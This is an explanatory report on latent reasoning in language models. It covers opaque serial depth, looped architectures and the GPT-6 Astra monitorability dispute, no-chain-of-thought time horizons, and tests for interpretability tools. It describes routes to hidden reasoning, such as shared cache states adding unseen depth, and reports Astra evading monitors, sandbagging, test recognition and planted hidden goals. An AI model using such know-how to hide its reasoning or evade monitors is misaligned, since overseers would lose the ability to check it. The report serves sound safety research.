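The figure of 30,960 for six latent steps assumes that nobody can read the latent tokens. If researchers found a way to read them fully, each would become a readable node where the search stops, and the opaque depth would drop back to 5,160 even though the model hadn't changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose definition this is, mention that the logit lens might already make some latent tokens readable, but they assume for their calculation that it doesn't. Opaque depth can also rise without any change in architecture. If a model's written reasoning became a private code, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would have an opaque depth of more than 50 million.

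Reading a latent token fully is a demanding standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, and searching hard for questions the reader can't answer. Another test replaces the node's content with a paraphrase that means the same to people. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something the reader missed. For latent tokens, this test requires a method that can turn vectors into words and words back into vectors. A probe that finds the 36 in a latent token would fall well short of a full reading, since the rest of the vector could hold information the probe misses.

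No decoding method could lower the figure under Redwood's rule, because the rule depends on how the latent tokens were produced. Redwood considers a system that translates its activations into text after every pass and then back into activations. If there were enough text to preserve all the information, this would work just like passing the activations directly, and the words might be an arbitrary code. Redwood also expects decoding to become less effective as models grow. Its figure is therefore better suited to comparing designs in advance, while DeepMind's version can reflect progress in interpretability.

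### Looped models

Looping is a comparatively modest way to add depth. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B sends the residual stream through its 22 layers twice, so layer 1 also acts as a 23rd layer. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. The user chooses how many times to repeat the middle four, and 32 repetitions bring the total to 132 layer applications.

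Running a layer again takes about as much computation as running a new one, but the model has fewer weights to store. Raschka cites experiments in which looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics and left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation before each token.

The loops normally add a fixed amount of depth per token, but this depends on how the model stores its earlier work. A transformer keeps the vectors that attention reads at each layer in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Looped models usually keep separate cache entries for each loop. The first loop at a new token then reads only what the first loop produced at earlier tokens and can't use the results of later loops. The Nanbeige developers tried sharing entries between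 the two loops. This halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate entries.

Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that sharing cache entries between loops can let earlier loops use the results of later ones. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has room for only five entries. Loop 6 then overwrites the entry from loop 1. At the next token, loop 1 reads the entry from loop 6, and the model can run five more loops on that result before passing it to the following token. After 1,000 tokens, a chain of computation could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. This could happen even if the written tokens were meaningless filler, which adds no serial depth in an ordinary transformer.

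Huginn's developers describe a scheme of this kind and, as Baert notes, say that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. The wiring makes this extra depth possible, but training may or may not teach a model to use it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

*The Information* published its report on looped layers in GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model. According to passages reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the report said looping makes a model reveal less of its thinking. It added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that people inside and outside OpenAI worried about developers taking the technique further.

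OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", from 2023. In that reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but unconfirmed, because Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

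The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why OpenAI would answer a question about loops with a figure for depth. If a four-layer model goes through its two middle layers three times, its activations pass through eight layers. For oversight, this is no worse than building a model with eight layers, which was always possible. By Redwood's formula, doubling the depth raises the total from 5,160 to 10,320, far below the millions that a thousand latent steps would produce. But GPT-4 may not be the best comparison. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

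Some critics found the reply reassuring. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but afterwards described the increase in opaque depth as minor. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned that other companies might go further and asked for an industry standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had assumed from the start that the looping was limited. He mainly feared that developers would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. TNW (2026) observed that people on both sides had signed the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt all co-wrote the paper, which warned about architectures that reason in activations.

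Baert objects that Pachocki did not explain how Astra's cache works or say whether the figure covers the computation behind one token or a whole answer. If the loops share cached states, the depth could be small per token and still grow with the length of the text. Baert suspects this partly because Astra does unusually well at silent arithmetic, but better training or shortcuts could also explain those results. One commenter replied that if OpenAI did share the cache in this way, its statements would be close to lies.

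The dispute became mixed up with a separate finding about monitorability, meaning how well a model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* quotes Astra's system card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra also sometimes evaded monitors in OpenAI's tests.

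Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, attributed this to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both architectural changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), also at OpenAI, gave three reasons in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, and because developers have to supervise those, training pressure can reach the reasoning too. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

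More depth could also help a model do more without writing, so greater silent ability does not rule out the loops as a cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the fall is too large to fit the earlier trend in capabilities, and lists looping and accidental pressure on the chain of thought among the possible causes. Raschka thinks no special cause is needed, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and so write less. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet hardly anyone concludes that Sol is much harder to interpret. The most direct test would compare two models trained alike except for the loops, but outsiders cannot do this with Astra.

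In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks AI companies to regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, measured by opaque serial depth. To settle the argument about Astra's depth, such a report would have to include how many times the model runs its layers, whether the loops share cached states, and whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer.

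## How hard a problem models can solve without writing

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can compute silently, but the model may use only a little of that depth. Researchers measure what models can do by giving them problems, allowing no writing before the answer, and counting the correct answers. Interpretability tests need these measurements because if a model gets a problem wrong, there may be no correct intermediate values to find.

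### The 50% time horizon

One way to express a problem's difficulty is the time people need to solve it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, researchers record how long each task takes people and whether the model succeeds, and fit a logistic curve. In simplified notation:

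p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 minutes and k = 1, a model would solve 80 percent of one-minute problems and 20 percent of 16-minute problems.

METR's figures are for agents that can reason in writing while they work on software tasks. In December 2025, Greenblatt applied the same measure to models answering easy competition mathematics problems with no chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

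### Think Fast

*Think Fast*, a much larger study from June 2026, extended this work to 43 benchmarks with over 30,000 questions. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the results for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

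The human times assume that people have a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones. The team also used a second scale, which measures a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. This scale leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved.

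Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The 3-minute estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon in minutes has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691), with doubling times of 246 to 387 days in individual domains. The doubling time is 437 days when the horizon is measured in tokens. For agents that reason in writing, METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

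Some of the questions test factual recall, so the horizon partly measures memory. The team thinks it still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly, because many of the questions depend heavily on reasoning. The results show how much models could do without writing out their reasoning, not that they hide it. They may underestimate this ability, since models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, and better prompts might help.

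### GPT-6 Astra

The trend in *Think Fast* pointed to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra probably passed the 7-minute mark in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on competition mathematics. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

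*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a rerun of 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Astra was instructed to give the answer as its first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored 77 percent on competition mathematics, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Astra scored 55 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent.

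Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to fit the curve properly. On the benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a k of only 0.276. A curve this flat implies that Astra would silently solve one in five of the problems that take people about 380 hours, which is hard to believe. The experimenters therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. Overall, they estimate that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

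The result depends heavily on those assumed zeros. One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* thought Astra might well solve half of a new set of problems that take two to four hours. They argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, the data would support only "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

### Why human minutes are not serial steps

Astra's horizon also varies enormously from one kind of problem to another:

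| Benchmark | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 15 seconds |
| Crosswords | 28 seconds |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions | 2.6 hours |

These figures are too far apart for human time to be a good measure of serial depth. People also spend time on work that a transformer can do in parallel or skip. Someone checking a long record for sabotage has to read it from beginning to end, while a transformer processes all of it at once. A student may try several methods in turn on a competition problem, while a model might test them side by side or remember a similar problem.

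Recall can save even more time. A student might need an afternoon to count the groups of order 8 from scratch, but a model may remember the answer. The student could work through ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2 in a few seconds, although it takes four steps as written. The arithmetic problem is far more useful for finding intermediate values.

### Chains of facts

Questions that link several facts give a more direct count of steps. Researchers call each link a hop. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to recall the year and then the host, which makes two hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model could also get the answer right because her name appeared near "United States" in its training data, or by guessing a common answer.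 They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together there.

Using invented facts rules out such shortcuts more reliably. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

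A model can therefore recall both facts separately and still fail to connect them. This may be because results move only upward through the layers. If a model looks up the second fact in layer 10 but retrieves the first only in layer 20, it can't use the first result in the second lookup. The result may also be in a format that the second lookup can't use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models answered new two-hop questions reliably when the second fact came from the same distribution as in training, but failed otherwise, even though they could recall both facts separately. A looped architecture that kept the format consistent across layers fixed this.

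Small models can fail even when the prompt supplies the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people and told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

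The largest models do much better. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and put each to Astra and Sol at least 20 times, with no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model had to find a capital city, the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

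| Clue to the city | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani concludes that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Astra sometimes gets questions wrong that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, which is far less than Astra's estimated horizon. The new questions also make it less likely that leaked test problems explain all of Astra's improvement.

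The count of hops is approximate. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might guess the airport without working out the river. But if Astra always did this, the earlier clues should not have mattered so much. The samples also repeat the same few questions, so they are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed on other questions with the same number of hops.

Astra also got every question right on the *Think Fast* lookup benchmark, which has chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent right. Astra's score doesn't necessarily mean that it can take ten steps in a row. If all the links are in the prompt, a model can join neighbouring ones in parallel, as with the shuffled cups, and finish in four rounds. A chain of facts recalled from memory is harder to shorten this way, because each lookup may depend on the previous answer.

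### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model that can't write down its steps may still benefit from extra text before the answer, even if that text is a row of dots or a second copy of the question. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler such as dots on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Small models could learn to use filler on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only with special training. Greenblatt later found that recent frontier models benefit from both filler and repeated questions without that training.

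Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with fixed filler sequences such as counting numbers, animal names and the digits of pi. Each sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the answer. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, the task and the filler. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with arithmetic expressions of five to seven nested operations. In four-digit multiplication, the fillers that helped most when the prompt contained no worked examples lowered accuracy when it contained ten.

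Repeating a question helps because every position in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. The model can then start more of the work in parallel, but each step must still happen in a higher layer than the one before.

The same limit applies to filler tokens. If a model has 40 layers and needs two for each squaring in a long chain, it can do at most 20 squarings. Adding 1,000 filler tokens gives it 40,000 more layer computations, but the twenty-first squaring would still need a 41st layer, unless the model is looped and its loops share cached states. The same tokens could help a lot in a search for two-digit numbers whose squares end in the number itself, because the model could test each candidate at a different position.

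Astra's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Its score on competition mathematics rose by about 2 points with 10 counting tokens, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500, but 1,000 tokens brought no further improvement. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, 10 tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

Filler can also change a model's answers without giving it more useful computation. With lists of fruits or animals as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell almost to zero, and the model often wrote long replies instead of short answers. Qwen3-235B kept some of its gain on multiplication even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The model can't have used those tokens to work on the problem, so the filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention or the positions of later tokens.

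### Problems that a tester can use

An experimenter with access to Astra's activations could study chains of four or five facts, but outside researchers generally have to use open models, which can do much less reasoning without writing. Given ten worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 90.6 percent of the time, yet it scores close to zero on the expressions with five to seven nested operations. This is roughly what one would expect if the number of sequential steps were the obstacle, because a model can compute all the digit products in parallel. However, the model may also have seen far more multiplications than nested expressions in training.

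For open models, suitable problems are therefore short expressions like the running example, or two-hop questions about well-known facts, such as those Merin used with Qwen2.5-7B. A tester first has to check which of these the chosen model answers correctly with written reasoning switched off, and can then add steps until accuracy drops. The tester should record accuracy by number of steps, since a set of "three-minute" problems could range from recalling a single fact to doing a long calculation.

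Repeating the question or adding filler may let a model solve slightly harder problems, but it also makes the intermediate values harder to locate. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so 100 filler tokens add 9,400 combinations of layer and position to search. When Baherwani and colleagues patched activations from a run with a helpful filler into a run with a less helpful one, changing a single position was not enough to transfer the benefit.

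## Why many-step problems make a good test

Suppose a researcher has a tool that turns activations into statements about what a model is working out. On most inputs, nobody can check those statements, because nobody knows what the model was working out. Short chains of arithmetic or facts are an exception, so researchers can use them to test such tools. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

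1. The problem has intermediate values that appear in neither the question nor the answer.
2. A model that reliably answers without writing must have formed those values, or something equivalent.
3. The tester knows the values in advance and can mark a reading right or wrong.
4. The model uses the values, so changing one should change the answer predictably.
5. Success on these problems says something about reasoning that matters in practice.

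### Values that the text doesn't give away

In the running example, ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2, a tool that only repeats the prompt or predicts the output can't produce the intermediate values 12, 36 and 30, except by luck.

The separation is less clean in models that make every digit a token, because the only new digit in these values is the 0 in 30. A problem such as (8 + 6) × 5 ÷ 2 avoids this, because its intermediate values, 14 and 70, share no digits with the question or the answer, 35.

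Questions about facts can also reveal their hidden step. To name the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, a model has to identify the country, but the university's name strongly hints at it. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases from their test set.

### Correct answers without the expected steps

A correct answer doesn't show that a model computed the intermediate steps. The model's state must differ between 7 + 5 and 7 + 7, because the final answers differ (15 and 18). But the model can answer correctly without treating 7 + 5 and 8 + 4 alike before the output. It could keep both operands separate and look up the answer at the end. With five operands from 1 to 9, there are only 59,049 problems of this form, so a large network could in principle store all the answers. Whether real models form the sum is therefore an empirical question.

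In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLPs with a network of features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and followed how these features influence one another. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. A parallel path handles only the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 is carried.

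An answer key based on the school method would fail a tool that correctly reported "near 92, ending in 5" and pass one that made up a textbook explanation. This happens because the key describes steps inside a single addition. A key that lists only the results between operations is safer. When Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the tracing did find 9 as a hidden step. The features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9 by default, but they also feed the multiplication if the context shows that more steps follow. Neither example shows how common its mechanism is, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose to present successes.

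Models can also skip intermediate results. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. When the steps appeared in the order needed to solve the problem, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step ones.

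The experimenters checked whether this model formed d by patching in activations from a problem with different numbers but the same d ("a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10"). The effect on the answer faded once the second line was complete, as expected if later steps depend only on d. When the other problem had a different d, the effect at that point was stronger.

With the lines shuffled, accuracy fell as problems got longer, and the model relied on a shortcut. The shortcut works on "a = 7 + 5, b = 3 + a, c = b − 4", because a solver can total 7 + 5 + 3 − 4 = 11 in any order without working out a or b. If the middle line is "b = 20 − a", the solver has to subtract 7 and 5, although the text adds them. The model failed on problems like this, where a variable comes after a minus sign. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of the time.

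For chained facts, a common shortcut is to associate the starting name directly with the answer. Yang and colleagues found that for 85 percent of the questions in an earlier test set, Compositional Celebrities, the starting name and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a public collection of training text. Models also scored about three times as high on a test that left the shortcuts in as on a similar test the researchers built without them.

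Once the shortcuts were gone, success depended heavily on the type of hidden value linking the two facts. When GPT-4o could supply both facts, it combined them 84.5 percent of the time if the hidden value was a country, but only 5.7 percent if it was a year. When hidden states from Mistral 7B were patched into other prompts, the model named the hidden value more often for countries than for years, which suggests that the successes come from forming that value.

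A model can also work through the steps and use the shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found, for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", both a path through Texas to Austin and a shortcut.

A model may answer a competition problem from memory. *MathArena* (2025) points out that widely used sets such as AIME 2024, from an American school contest, are available online, which makes it hard to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model will rarely guess one correctly, but it can recall a memorised answer without computing any intermediate values.

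If the expected values don't show up, the tool may have failed, or the model may never have formed them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined 67 single-digit arithmetic questions that the looped model Huginn answered correctly. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate value should have risen in the lens's ranking before the answer. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops with the answer ahead, though their order reversed around the sixth loop for most questions. Either explanation could apply here. A tester needs independent evidence that the model formed the value, such as the patching results for the ordered chains, before counting such a miss against the tool.

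### More than one correct route

With an answer key, a tester can score a tool on thousands of problems without having to judge whether each description sounds plausible. But even the running example has several correct solutions:

| Route to 15 | Results on the way |
|---|---|
| ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2 | 12, 36, 30 |
| (7 + 5) × 1.5 − 3 | 12, 18 |
| (7 + 5 − 2) × 3 ÷ 2 | 12, 10, 30 |
| (7 × 3 + 5 × 3 − 6) ÷ 2 | 21, 15, 36, 30 |

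A tester who expects 12, 36 and 30 will wrongly mark down a tool that correctly reads 18. But if the tester accepts every value in the table, seven numbers below 40 count as correct, and a tool that outputs small numbers at random will often match one. The last route also passes through 5 × 3 = 15, which is also the answer, so a reading of 15 could be either the intermediate value or the answer.

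One safeguard is to fix the answer key before looking at any activations, then score the same readings against the key for a different problem. A tool that just lists common numbers will score about equally well against both keys. The tester can also choose operations that are awkward to rearrange, such as squaring a sum. Computing (7 + 5)² takes two operations, while the expanded form, 7² + 2 × 7 × 5 + 5², takes six.

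The steps a model takes can differ between training runs, even on the same kind of problem. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied small models that used latent tokens to solve a three-step polynomial task. In most settings, the intermediate values became readable in the expected order. In some runs, however, the third value became readable without clear evidence of the second.

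When the route is unknown, a tester can infer one from the readings and check whether it also holds for other problems with the same structure. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* uses a check of this kind, requiring a given latent token to perform the same step in all problems that share a structure.

### Predicting a changed answer

If the model uses the 36, replacing it with 40 should change the answer to (40 − 6) ÷ 2 = 17. Damaging the network could also change the answer, but it would rarely produce 17. The prediction depends on which value the tester replaces. Replacing the 12 with 40 should give 57, and replacing the 30 with 40 should give 20.

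Chains of facts allow similar predictions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the Jacobian lens's "spider" vector with its "ant" vector changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the predicted answer the model's top choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

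The "spider" vector might have worked only because it already contained a trace of the answer "8". To test this, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the hidden step, the animal, worked about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to have used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

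In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small whole numbers elsewhere, or the format it uses for them may not match the vectors that the lens associates with number words. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that a similar mismatch could explain why models fail to combine facts they know.

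A swap can therefore fail even if the model uses the value. It could also fail because a shortcut still produces the old answer, though this didn't happen with the Dallas prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Swaps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Merin used problems in which a model computes b from two digits, then adds it to or subtracts it from another number. In 30 percent of pairs, swapping the part of the state that seemed to hold b changed the b that the model later wrote. But that part also contained a digit copied from the question, and when the swap left the copied digit unchanged, the rate fell to 2 percent.

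The experiment also included two comparisons, replacing the whole state and replacing a random part of it. If replacing the whole state at some position has no effect, no value stored there can matter. If replacing a random part has as much effect as replacing the supposed value, the result is not evidence about that value.

### From arithmetic to motives

Researchers want to read silent reasoning mainly for safety. Ward and colleagues warn that if models can reason extensively without writing, developers and monitors will find it hard to understand the models' motivations and catch dangerous planning. Computing 36 is harmless, so the test is useful for safety only if success at finding the 36 carries over to finding motivations and dangerous plans.

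Some evidence suggests that findings from bare sums carry over to less tidy text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the minute a measurement ended in an astronomical table. The same feature helped the model predict a journal's publication year from its volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. These texts contained no explicit addition problems, but the hidden steps were still arithmetic.

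A motive has no comparable answer key. It may be a matter of degree, and people may disagree about how to describe it. It may also influence everything a model writes without being a result that a later step uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example with a Spanish passage. When the model had to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. If a motive influenced the model the way the language influenced the continuation, a tool could pass every arithmetic test and still fail to find the representation that mattered.

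Some dangerous behaviour may need very few steps. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes about zero to three hops. Avoiding detection when people are looking for it would take more, and a model escaping its developers' control would take many. If so, following a ten-step calculation wouldn't help much with the simplest cases. For those, a tester would need to know what a decision to do badly looks like in the activations.

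A tool can also do worse on arithmetic than on other concepts. The lens swaps countries more reliably than number words, so a low score on sums could understate how well it reads concepts that have their own names.

Motives have no answer key, and the closest substitute is a change in behaviour. In Anthropic's safety evaluations, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised a staged test. Removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This supports the idea that the model recognised the test, but less precisely than getting 17 after replacing 36 with 40, since many kinds of interference could make a model behave worse. Success on arithmetic shows that a tool can recover something a model computed but never wrote, which is a good reason to try the tool on motives, but its readings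 of motives would still need separate evidence.

### Planted secrets and questions about the prompt

In another kind of test, which is closer to the safety concern, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a tool can find it. Anthropic tried the Jacobian lens on two such models. One had learned to appease the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

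Researchers know what secret goal they trained the model to have, so they can check a tool's answers here too. But each model usually provides only one such goal. Twenty models would give twenty results, while a thousand arithmetic problems with three intermediate values each would give three thousand. The goal also stays the same from one prompt to the next, so a tool can collect hints over many prompts, whereas it has to find an intermediate value like the 36 in a single pass. A goal that was deliberately trained in may also be easier to detect than one that develops on its own. Models with planted goals are better for testing whether a tool can find goals at all, and arithmetic is better for measuring how often the tool is right and whether it gets the order of the steps right.

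A simpler test is whether the tool can identify something mentioned in the prompt, such as a colour or number. This test has an exact answer key and works even with models that can't do silent arithmetic, but a tool can pass it by reading copies of the prompt's words inside the model. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, Merin could identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence with 99 to 100 percent accuracy at the last token of the prompt. The probe had to compare prompts that differed only in that word. Passing this test is weak evidence that a tool could find a result the model had to compute.

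A probe's failure to read copied content is not conclusive either. Merin's ordinary probes mostly missed copied digits, but they did not have this problem with a computed value in small transformers trained from scratch. Those transformers were trained on much less varied text than full-size language models, so the result may not hold for the larger models.

### Controls

The numbers should be new to the model. Random operands help if their range is large enough. Using two-digit operands raises the number of problems of the running example's form from 59,049 to about 5.9 billion. Lin and colleagues also removed test problems whose opening steps had appeared in training, even under different variable names, because the model might have memorised the intermediate results. *MathArena* tests models on competition problems as soon as a new contest comes out. Subramani wrote new questions and left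 the answers out of the main post so that future models wouldn't learn them from it.

The test also needs a direct-answer baseline to check that the model, with written reasoning switched off, solves the problems much more often than it could by guessing. Yang and colleagues looked for guessable questions by removing the key information, for instance by replacing Scarlett Johansson's name with "the person". They excluded any question the model still answered correctly.

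The tester should also compare a model's accuracy with and without latent tokens, because the model may not need them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that latent reasoning lowered accuracy on a set of school word problems by 2.4 percent compared with answering directly, although another team had reported a gain of 4.88 percent.

The tester then has to show that the hidden steps are necessary, because some chains let a solver ignore most of the work. If a late step multiplies by zero, the earlier steps don't affect the answer, and dividing and rounding down can also erase differences between earlier values. The tester can check for this by changing each operand in turn and confirming that the correct answer changes. Putting some variables after a minus sign guards against the shortcut of adding up the numbers in any order.

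Blocking the path between steps provides more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues studied ordered chains in which each step took up six tokens. When they limited attention to six tokens, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once attention could reach the previous step's result.

The last control checks that the reader (the probe or other tool) isn't solving the problem itself. Merin trains the same kind of probe on the activations and on a bare list of the problem's digits, and counts only the accuracy that the activations add beyond what the digits give. Even then, the model may have mixed the digits in a generic way that makes both their sum and their difference readable. Each problem therefore has a twin with the opposite operation. If 7 + 5 becomes 7 − 5, the copied digits stay the same but the needed value changes from 12 to 2, and the reading should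 change too. When the reader is itself a language model, the tester can give another model only the question and the answer and ask it to guess the steps. If its guesses score just as well, the readings don't show that the reader found those steps in the activations.

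## What makes sequential computation hard to decode from activations

A tester with an answer key knows which values to look for, but not where the model stores them or in what form. In the running example, the activations may contain 12, 36 and 30 even though neither a lens nor a probe can find them. Some obstacles affect even a single value, while others grow with the number of steps.

### Many quantities in one vector

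At any position, the residual stream may have to carry the current word, its grammatical role, the topic, copied digits and several intermediate values. A vector with 4,096 entries can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. They can do so if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

A sum of vectors can be ambiguous when their directions overlap. Suppose a state is a vector with only two entries, and arrows of equal length represent three values: 12 at 0°, 30 at 60° and 36 at 120°. Adding the arrows for 12 and 36 gives exactly the arrow for 30, so a state that holds both 12 and 36 is identical to one that holds only 30.

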